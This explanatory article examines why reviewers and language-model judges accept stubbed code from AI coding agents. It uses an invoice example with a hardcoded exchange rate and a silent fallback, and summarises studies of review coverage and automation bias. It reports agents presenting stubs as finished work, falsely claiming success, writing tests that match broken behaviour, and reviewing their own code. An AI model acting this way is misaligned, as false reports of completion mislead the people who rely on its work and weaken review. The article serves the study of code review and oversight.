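# Why human reviewers and language-model graders accept stubbed implementations

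## What is a stubbed implementation, and what is meant to catch it?

A stubbed implementation, or stub, is code that has a feature's name, signature and often documentation, but doesn't do what the feature is supposed to do. Programmers have long written stubs on purpose, usually so they can run a program before every part of it is written. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own to complete programming tasks, also write stubs. This becomes a problem when an agent presents a stub as finished work and nobody notices.

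Agents usually deliver their work as a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes with a description, submitted for review before being merged into the project. The reviewer may be a person or another language model. A false acceptance occurs when the reviewer judges work correct or complete when it is neither, and a false rejection occurs when the reviewer fails good work. Few researchers have planted stubs in pull requests and counted which reviewers accept them. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as ordinary incorrect code, descriptions that do not match the code, and agents' false claims of success. A reviewer who is good at catching one of these may still be poor at catching stubs.

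### An invoice feature with four faults

Suppose a company that has always billed in US dollars asks an agent to add multi-currency support to its invoices. The agent opens a pull request containing this code:

```python
def get_rate(currency, day):
    """Return the official daily rate from currency to USD."""
    return 1.08

def convert(amount, currency, day):
    rate = get_rate(currency, day)
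    try:
        save_rate(currency, day, rate)
    except StorageError:
        pass
    return round(amount * rate, 2)

def refund(invoice, amount):
    if invoice.currency != "USD":
        raise NotImplementedError
    return send_refund(invoice, amount)
```

It adds one test:

```python
def test_convert():
    assert convert(100, "EUR", date(2026, 3, 2)) == 108
```

The description reads "full multi-currency support, all tests pass". One more piece of code matters, although the agent never touched it. Every night an export job sends the invoices to the accounting system:

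```python
def export_row(invoice):
    return [invoice.id, invoice.total, "USD"]
```

The function `get_rate` is a hardcoded return, a stub that returns a fixed value instead of computing one. It ignores both the currency and the day, so the program turns an invoice for 10,000 yen into a bill for 10,800 dollars without crashing.

The branch that handles euro refunds raises `NotImplementedError`, Python's built-in exception for code that has not been written yet. Dollar refunds work as before. A euro refund request triggers an error that the person on duty can see.

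The two lines beginning with `except StorageError` are a silent fallback, which is code that hides a failure by catching the error and carrying on or returning a default. If the database rejects the write, the invoice still goes out, and the company keeps no record of the rate it used. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) describes a close match as the typical form of this fault in AI-written code, a function that returns the status "ok" whether or not it saved the data. Parris also scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files for patterns that conceal failure, and found 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group. However, the scanner is Parris's own, and it covers more patterns than silent fallbacks.

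The export job contains no stub. It was correct while every invoice was in dollars, but nobody connected it to the new code, so an invoice for 100 euros now reaches the accounts as 100 dollars.

### When a stub is legitimate

Most stubs are harmless, and some are good practice. The Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions* page gives two proper uses for `NotImplementedError`. The first is in abstract methods, which a general class declares and more specific classes implement. For example, a `PaymentProvider` class might declare `charge` and leave the details to separate classes for cards and bank transfers. The second is in a class still under development, where the exception shows that the real implementation has to be added. As the tutorial site Real Python explains, Python can also enforce abstract methods by not allowing objects to be created from a formally abstract class, so the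 exception is mainly useful in base classes that don't use that mechanism.

Testers also use stubs. A test double, such as a fake exchange-rate service that needs no network connection, replaces a real component while a test runs. Meszaros (2007) reserves the term "test stub" for a double that feeds chosen values or errors into the code under test, and uses "temporary test stub" for one that stands in only until the real component is ready. A `get_rate` that always returns 1.08 would be unremarkable in a folder of tests, where a fixed rate makes the expected answers easy to work out, but it is a fault in the billing code.

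Some stubs are agreed scaffolding. *A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026) describes a developer who puts off writing a unit-conversion function and leaves its body as an instruction to abort, with the comment "Not Implemented". Marron and Barr would rather have the language itself record the gap. Their example language, Bosque, lets a programmer put a "hole" where the body should go, along with conditions that the eventual code must satisfy, and the system recognises the hole when the program runs. Researchers also create scaffolding deliberately, as Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* To compare human and agent code, they deleted the bodies of working functions, kept the signatures, and asked agents to fill in the bodies again.

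In all of these uses, the people who depend on the code can know what is missing. The refund branch in the invoice example would be fine by Python's convention if the description had said that foreign refunds were still to come. But the description claimed full support, which makes it a false success. A false success is an agent's claim to have completed a task when the artifact (the code, files or database state it left behind) shows that it did not. The term applies whatever the agent's motive. Deception is a narrower term, which *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reserves for cases where the agent misrepresents the situation in pursuit of a goal. An agent that lost track of the refund branch would produce a false success without deceiving anyone in that sense.

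It can be hard to tell from a function's text whether it is a stub. Patel and colleagues had to write a rule for this when they asked a language model to label agents' code. Their "incomplete" category covers empty bodies, exceptions with messages such as "not implemented", and return statements next to a comment that defers the work. A function that just returns a constant doesn't count unless it also has a placeholder comment or similar wording, since the constant may be the intended implementation. This rule is sensible and would catch the refund branch, but it would probably miss `get_rate`, which has no such comment. A reader could recognize `get_rate` as a stub only from its docstring or from knowing how exchange rates work.

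### Two cases from practice

In *The Agentic Harness Problem*, the developer Eric Mann describes giving a team of AI agents a detailed specification for an animated demonstration of threshold signing, a cryptographic method in which several parties jointly produce a signature without any of them holding the whole key. The agents wrote correct cryptographic building blocks, the opening scenes on key generation, and a polished set of bonus scenes. But scenes 5 to 11, which covered the signing ceremony and were the point of the project, were placeholder stubs. Scenes 12 and 13 were complete, but the main program treated scenes 5 to 14 as placeholders, so users could not reach either one.

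The signing function was wrong in a subtler way. It signed with only one party's private key, so the signature matched that party's public key instead of the combined one. A code comment described this as "simplified signing for demonstration". The tests passed because the agents had written them against the broken behaviour. Mann blames the process more than the agents, because nobody had checked that the milestone for the signing scenes was assigned. Some of these stubs may well have begun as legitimate scaffolding that nobody went back to finish.

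The other case comes from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and app-building tools, tested as of November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In a journal app, a button was supposed to produce an AI-written summary of the day's entry. The agent hadn't asked the user for an access key to the AI service and had used a placeholder instead, so every call failed and the app showed a hardcoded line beginning "Today was a good day". In another version of the failure, the code caught the error and logged it in the developer console, while the user saw a "Generating…" message that never went away.

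The journal app combines a silent fallback with a hardcoded value, which is worse than either fault alone. Someone who tries the button once, after a good day, sees a plausible summary. These two cases don't show how common such stubs are, but in both, unfinished work looked finished in ordinary use or under test.

### The checkpoints, in order

The usual checks on an agent's pull request are a compiler and linter, then tests, the agent's own report, a language-model judge and a human reviewer, though teams differ in the details. In GitHub's process, as AI Engineer's *coding agents* page describes it, the agent starts from an issue, prepares a draft pull request and runs tests. A review can send the pull request back for revision, and the agent cannot merge it itself.

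**Compiler and linter.** A compiler or type checker confirms that code is well formed and that its parts fit together. All four faults pass, since 1.08 is a valid number and raising an exception is a legal way to leave a function. A linter searches the text for suspicious patterns, and might flag `get_rate` for never using its arguments. Many linters also warn about handlers that catch every exception, but the handler in `convert` names a single type. Parris argues that general-purpose tools look for security holes, style problems and known bug patterns, and so can pass code that conceals its failures throughout. This understates what linters can catch in the crudest cases, but it fits the invoice example. The export job's code has no suspicious pattern for a linter to find.

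**Tests.** A test runs some of the code and compares the result with an expected value, so it can't check lines it doesn't run. The invoice test passes because its expected answer contains the same constant as the stub. Nothing in the pull request tests a foreign refund, a failed save or the export. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) found that such gaps are normal. The study examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of the 4,387 that changed code other than tests, 50.4% changed no test. In the Python projects that could be built, the test suites never ran 82.3% of the new lines that raise an exception, or 81.0% of the new lines inside blocks that catch one. The study measured coverage and did not look for stubs, and most of those lines are presumably honest error handling. But the refund branch and the save handler are in these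 two kinds of code, which the tests mostly missed.

Coverage reports, which list the lines that tests missed, can leave out stubs by design. Coverage.py, which produces these reports for Python, by default ignores any line that holds only `...`, a common placeholder for a function body. The sample settings in its *Configuration reference* also exclude lines containing `raise NotImplementedError`. This makes sense for abstract methods, which tests have no reason to reach. With these exclusions, the invoice project's report would list nothing missing in `refund` if older tests already covered dollar refunds.

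**The agent's final report.** This is the closing message or pull request description in which the agent states what it did. It is an unusual checkpoint because the agent is describing its own work, yet later reviewers often read it first. The trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results during the task, can show whether the agent ever looked up an exchange rate. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) classifies mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code. The most common type, at 45.4% of mismatches, was a claim to have made changes that the agent had not implemented, and "full multi-currency support" would belong in this group. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. These percentages are shares of the mismatched descriptions, not of all pull requests, and they cover false descriptions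 in general.

A **language-model judge** is a language model asked to decide whether a piece of work is correct or complete. Whoever sets it up chooses what it sees. Often that is the task and the diff, which shows the lines a change added and removed, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. Some set-ups add the final report, the test results or the trajectory. A tool-using judge can also open files, run code and query the environment before deciding, so it could find the export job or call `get_rate` with yen.

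Patel and colleagues gave their judge a human-written version of each function to compare with the agent's, an advantage judges don't usually have. A person who could see the judge's reasoning audited 50 of its labels and found 48 correct on the distinction the study relied on, which was whether the agent had changed how the code checks inputs or handles errors. A judge reviewing the invoice pull request has no correct `get_rate` to compare with the stub, so it must work out from the task what a real one would contain.

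**The human reviewer.** The last reviewer is a person, who typically sees the diff, the description, a passing test result, and perhaps comments from automated reviewers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues, who found that bots review agents' pull requests more often than human ones from the same popular projects. A reviewer who relies on these signals may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. But a human reviewer can also do more than any earlier checkpoint, such as open any file, run the program, or ask a colleague what a feature is for. How much reviewers check depends on how much time they have and what makes them suspicious, and some unfinished work does get merged.

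In the invoice case, a reviewer who reads the diff closely can see the constant rate, the refund branch and the save handler. The export job doesn't appear in the diff because the agent didn't change it. To find that fault, the reviewer has to already know the job exists or search the project for every place that reads an invoice total.

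## How much review does AI-written code get, and how often does unfinished work pass?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. All were in projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like). Of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, agents alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone 10.1%, and both together 31.1%. People therefore had a recorded part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests. These figures cover good and bad code alike, so they don't measure how often people missed a stub.

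Some of the missing reviews probably happened, because Duma and colleagues counted comments and would have missed any maintainer who read the code and approved it without commenting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company and found that about half had human approval without any written comment, though it is unknown how carefully those approvers read the code.

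Project habits also affect how much review a pull request gets. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same projects, and people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the ag 'pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Their comments differed, though. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Some of the remaining comments didn't involve close reading either, because the study counts merge notices and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as "human review".

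Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted formal reviews, which on GitHub can be bare approvals, instead of comments. They studied merged pull requests in the open repositories of AI developers and other large organisations up to mid-2026. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For accounts that used automation to merge 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

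Whether code gets human review seems to depend more on how much code there is than on who or what wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month at their company, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. But as AI use spread and the number of pull requests grew, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% across the company.

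### Longer conversations about agents' code

The finding that most agent pull requests get no review is compatible with a well-known result that seems to contradict it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds when the code came from an agent. That figure measures the length of conversations that a human reviewer had already started about a particular block of code, so pull requests without comments don't enter the average. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, were human reviews of agents' code.

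The difference is also small. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about a fifth of a comment. Some of the extra length comes from the agents' own replies, which can take up the reviewer's time without making the review deeper. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

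The content of the comments better indicates how closely people read. When humans reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. Asking why `get_rate` ignores its arguments would be this kind of comment, and would probably expose the stub.

Automated reviewers now do much of the reviewing. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a median wait of one to five minutes for the first AI review of an AI-written pull request. But Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted only 16.6% of agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, and that more than 85% of the conversations agents opened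 ended after the first comment. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the same agent had written the code.

### More code for each reviewer

Code is getting less human review, partly because there is more of it to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target of doubling output, so the pressure was probably stronger than in most places.

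Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those asked what had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 60% said they met overly large changes more often and 13% said less often. On thoroughness, 47% said their reviews fell short of what they wanted more often, and 19% said less often. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of colleagues waiting for a decision. Each comparison rests on about 240 to 320 answers, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable responses.

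The survey doesn't support every complaint about AI-written code. Respondents were evenly split on whether pull requests now lacked evidence of testing more or less often than before. They also reported no clear change in how often colleagues merged code that the respondents had wanted to review first. Although 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, those who used it for review were no less likely to struggle with the volume. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review.

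*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change that Meta developers merged rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams, Banga and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't say by how much.

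Meta's response was RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. It combines fixed rules, a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, and a language-model reviewer. RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. These lower rates are partly expected because RADAR is meant to select low-risk changes. Reverts and incidents are also poor measures of stubs. For example, a stub that returns a constant exchange rate might cause neither until somebody checked an invoice. The language-model reviewer also treats "defensive programming additions" as a sign of safety, and a silent fallback can look very much like such an addition.

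The LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders found broadly the same strain, but its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* that 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, a less convenient result for the sponsor. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of 137 developers said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it.

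These answers are hard to reconcile with the GitHub records, but both could be accurate. Developers may check an agent's work on their own machines before they open a pull request, and GitHub doesn't record those checks. "Manual review" can also mean very different things. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A reviewer in either group could easily approve the invoice feature.

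### When the description doesn't match the code

The closest thing to a large count of unfinished work that reached reviewers is a study of false descriptions. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues examined 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents and found a clear mismatch between the description and the code in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The most common type was what they call "phantom changes", the claimed but missing changes described earlier.

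They found the 406 with a formula instead of reading every pull request. The score is

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part, scope, measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The second checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, and the third checks whether the wording fits the type of task. A pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch.

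To test the formula, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed about 45% of the clear mismatches the researchers found. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of mismatches would be closer to 2.4% than 1.7%. This correction is rough because the 600 weren't a simple random sample.

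The formula also doesn't measure whether a function works. The invoice pull request has a short description and little code, mentions tests and includes one, and uses wording that suits a new feature. It would probably score well, even though its claim of "full multi-currency support" is false. The 1.7% also leaves out many cases where an agent did most of a task and overstated the rest, because Gong and colleagues counted partly accurate descriptions as matching.

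The "Placeholder/Incomplete" category, which covers 18.8% of the mismatches, refers to generic or boilerplate text in the description, not to placeholder code.

The headline result is that maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. That suggests reviewers are good at spotting false descriptions, but most of the gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot:

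| Agent | Mismatched pull requests | Share of mismatched merged | Share of others merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All except Copilot | 172 | 62% | about 82% |

With Copilot excluded, maintainers merged most of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions (107 of 172). These pull requests were still less likely to be merged than others, and the association held in a statistical model that accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

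Copilot's figure may be very low because some of its mismatches are drafts that the agent never filled in, which a maintainer can reject without careful reading. This would fit Gong and colleagues' advice to check that a pull request contains any changes at all, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". The invoice feature is much harder to reject because it contains working code around its stubs.

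Gong and colleagues and Duma and colleagues started from the same collection of 33,596 pull requests, so their figures can be combined. Maintainers merged about 18,400 of the 23,247 pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied, while Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 of the whole collection. Even if all 5,350 were merged, maintainers merged at least 13,000 agent pull requests with no recorded human review. The collection dates from 2025, and agents and review habits have changed since then.

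### Counting stubs in merged code

No published study appears to have counted the stubs in agents' merged code. Studies have counted stubs in unreviewed code, unfinished pull requests that reviewers rejected, and comments in which developers admit that something is missing.

In *Decalage* (2026), small language models wrote code from software requirements, and more than a quarter of the functions they produced were stubs. Functions with empty bodies made up 18.2% of the total. Other stubs only printed some output, or had a comment such as "in a real implementation" where the logic should have been. One model, OpenCoder, wrote stubs for 40.9% to 49.2% of its functions. These models are much weaker than the ones behind current coding agents, so the rates can't be applied to agents' pull requests. They do show that stubs can be common in code written by language models.

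Two studies of rejected pull requests differ on how often faulty or unfinished code was the reason. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 15 of 600 rejected agent pull requests, or 2.5%, failed because the implementation was incomplete, and another 19 because it was incorrect. More often, reviewers had abandoned the pull request. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 15.3% of closed, unmerged pull requests to incorrect or incomplete fixes. The second study covered only bug fixes, which may be easier to judge because reviewers can compare them with a reported problem.

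Neither figure measures how often reviewers let unfinished work through. If reviewers rejected few pull requests as incomplete, agents may rarely have submitted incomplete work, or reviewers may rarely have noticed it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many stubs the pull requests originally contained.

Another approach is to search merged code for self-admitted technical debt, shortcuts or unfinished work that developers acknowledge in comments, often with the word "TODO". *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created* (2026) looks at 81 such comments that also mention an AI tool. In 33, developers admitted a design problem, such as a temporary workaround, and in 17 they had put off testing. One comment reads "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". The sample includes only developers who acknowledged the problem and named the tool, so it can't show how common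 the problem is. Leaving AI-written code untested is also a different fault from leaving it unfinished.

A wider search for TODO markers would still miss many stubs. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (2026) points out that this kind of research depends on somebody having written an admission, and on judging what the comment means in context. The comment in Mann's threshold-signing project, "simplified signing for demonstration", contains none of the usual keywords. In the invoice feature, a search for `NotImplementedError` would find the refund branch but not the constant exchange rate, the silent fallback or the forgotten export job. The same search would also flag legitimate abstract methods, so researchers would have to check each result by hand.

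Searching for functions that return constants has the opposite problem, since it flags many correct functions. Patel and colleagues avoided many of these false alarms by also requiring placeholder wording, but their rule misses the hardcoded returns that look most like finished code.

General quality scans don't measure how often stubs pass review. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks maintainability, correctness and security problems in AI-written code but has no separate category for stubs. Even if a scanner flagged the stub in `get_rate`, it would probably appear in the totals as a minor maintainability problem.

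Developers' activity after merging is also an unreliable guide to unfinished work. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier work, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures could easily miss stubs. A developer who later writes the euro refund code might call it a new feature, and the study would then count the repair of a stub as ordinary progress. The study would also miss stubs that nobody has noticed, because they don't lead to repairs.

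Companies that keep defect records could search them for stubs, but in the LeadDev survey only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, and 24% said theirs tracked no code review metrics.

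## Do reviewers trust the machine too much, or code that looks finished?

One possible explanation for unfinished work getting through review is automation bias, in which the reviewer trusts the machine instead of checking. The idea comes from research on people who work with automated aids, much of it about aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with help from a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had its help did worse at monitoring than people who didn't. They made errors of omission, missing a problem because the computer gave no alert, and errors of commission, following its advice even though other available, correct information contradicted it.

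Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing research and concluded that both errors depend heavily on attention. People look less at the underlying information when an automated system seems to be handling it, especially when they are busy with other tasks. They look even less after the system has performed reliably for a long time. The bias appeared in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

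Code review now meets most of these conditions, since reviewers have more pull requests to review and coding agents are often right. Suppose an AI reviewer looks at the invoice pull request first. The human reviewer makes an error of omission if the AI comments only on a variable name in `convert` and the human then never examines `get_rate`. The human makes an error of commission if the AI praises the error handling and the human accepts the silent fallback despite the visible `pass`.

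In both cases the aid is a tool that judges code. People also use "automation bias" to mean going easy on code because a machine wrote it. The original research doesn't directly support this extension, because a piece of code isn't advice about whether the code is correct. Still, trust in a coding agent could plausibly carry over to its output. If it does, reviewers who are told that an AI wrote the code should accept it more often, even when it has faults, than reviewers who see the same code but aren't told.

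### Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

The largest direct test found no such effect. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes. The set included a proposed revision to a piece of code, made in response to a reviewer's comment, which participants could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI, and they controlled for whether it was correct.

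Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. The label had no statistically significant effect on their decisions, and there was no clear evidence that the effect of complexity differed between the two labels.

The experiment's null result is good evidence against a large label effect but weak evidence against a small one. If half the participants saw each label and each made one decision, a simple comparison of acceptance rates near 50% would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points. If only half the participants saw an incorrect revision, the gap would have to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection. The experiment also tested incorrect revisions in general, which may be easier or harder to spot than stubs.

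Earlier experiments also give little sign that labelling code as machine-written makes reviewers lenient. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests that appeared to come from a man, a woman or a machine, and the students accepted the machine's slightly less often. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool from before language models. Tang and colleagues studied 28 students and found that those who knew a language model had written the code checked it more in some respects and did better at some of the work.

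In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study how labelling code as AI-generated affects the way reviewers read it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all of the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of open-source projects. In two of the four files, a highlighted header credited one or two pieces of code to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same pieces without the header.

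The label made people look at the code for longer. Khojah and colleagues measured fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and modelled their total duration on a natural logarithmic scale. The label's estimated effect was 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56), or roughly 39% more time (9% to 75%). The increase was negligible for short, simple code but about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line piece.

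Khojah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people did not read the labelled code more thoroughly. They based this on saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations, which tend to be short in careful reading and long in skimming. The label's effect on saccade length was 0.01, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.10. Saccade length is a narrow measure of thoroughness, because a reviewer who reads a function twice may make jumps of the same size both times. The extra time is also hard to interpret, because a highlighted header and an interesting prompt can draw the eye regardless of what the reader thinks of AI.

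It is unknown whether the extra seconds helped anyone find a mistake. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, such as wrong variables and wrong function calls, to make the reviews realistic. But they didn't score whether participants found the faults, and they told participants this in advance.

The interviews afterwards dealt more directly with the kind of trust involved in automation bias. Twenty participants said they had judged all the code the same way, while the other twelve had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. One test manager expected logical errors mainly from people and quality problems mainly from AI. A reviewer with that expectation might suggest a clearer name for `get_rate` without checking where the rate comes from.

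Another habit could help reviewers catch stubs. Seven participants treated the prompt as a requirement and repeatedly checked the code against it to see whether the tool had produced what was requested. Almost any stub fails that comparison. If the prompt asks for "the official daily rate", `return 1.08` would look wrong at once, but the same line can pass as a reasonable constant when the reviewer only considers whether the code is well written.

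Labels about human authors seem to work similarly. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) showed 37 students six patches to a Java charting library. They labelled each patch as high or low priority and its author as a senior developer at $100 an hour or a junior at $40. Both labels changed where the students looked. High-priority patches also took more visual effort and got higher quality ratings, although Yabesi and colleagues had controlled the patches' actual quality. But neither label significantly changed whether the students accepted a patch. The preprint contains stray text and a figure from a different experiment, about GitHub Copilot, so its details deserve some caution.

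### Stated distrust and rising approval

Asked directly, most reviewers say they trust AI-written code less. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Their initial trust was lower for the AI-written ones in 64.9% of cases, the same in 24.3% and higher in 10.9%. They also reported stricter standards for approval:

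| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If a doubt remains, approve and document it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If a doubt remains, block until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

These answers are self-reports, and they are hard to reconcile with the records on GitHub, where Zhong and colleagues found that reviewers asked fewer questions aimed at understanding a change when an agent had written it. If reviewers did what the answers describe, few stubs would get through. A reviewer who reasoned through all the critical cases of the invoice feature, for example, would try a second currency and find the constant rate. The people in the survey may be more careful than average, but people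 also often misreport how they read. Many participants in the eye-tracking experiment said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the only measurable change was in time.

The survey question about remaining doubts is also of limited use for stubs, because it assumes reviewers have noticed something. It covers what they do when part of a change "seemed probably not wrong" but they can't verify it in time. A strict policy on doubts wouldn't stop reviewers from accepting a stub that raises none.

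Reviewers' distrust may also wear off. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the tenth of reviews done with the least reviewer experience and the tenth done with the most, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

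The approval rate for agents' pull requests rose while the rate for human pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. Smaller changes don't explain it either, because the typical size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many uneventful reviews. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of -0.556). This is weaker support than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to complain about, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues also found that experience mattered more than the passing of time, but the two are hard to separate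 because they increase together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

The larger problem is that Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality. All four of the agents they compared were updated during 2025. If the agents' code improved, reviewers could have been right to approve more of it, and they could have commented less because there was less to correct. Higher approval rates would reflect automation bias only if reviewers were accepting more bad code, and we can't tell that from approval rates alone.

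Newer data also provide some evidence against a decline in oversight. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. Reviewers could still be habituating, since they could be reviewing more pull requests but each one less carefully. The trend also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if these developers count as independent reviewers, and less if they don't.

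People can be careless about what an agent asks them to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands, though approving a command is a much quicker decision than reviewing code.

### Code that looks finished

The rival explanation is that reviewers put too much trust in code that looks finished. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "surface plausibility" for code that reads as clean and idiomatic, whether or not it is correct. They propose that it makes reviewers less wary, so they read less deeply and miss more. Scepticism towards AI code should have the opposite effect, making reviewers read more closely and slowly. It can offset the effect of surface plausibility, and it grows when reviewers notice how much an AI's output varies between attempts.

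This would explain why labels have so little effect on verdicts, since a reviewer who reacts to tidy code will react to it under either label. It would also explain how practitioners who distrust AI in general can still be reassured by tidy code and approve a particular piece of its work.

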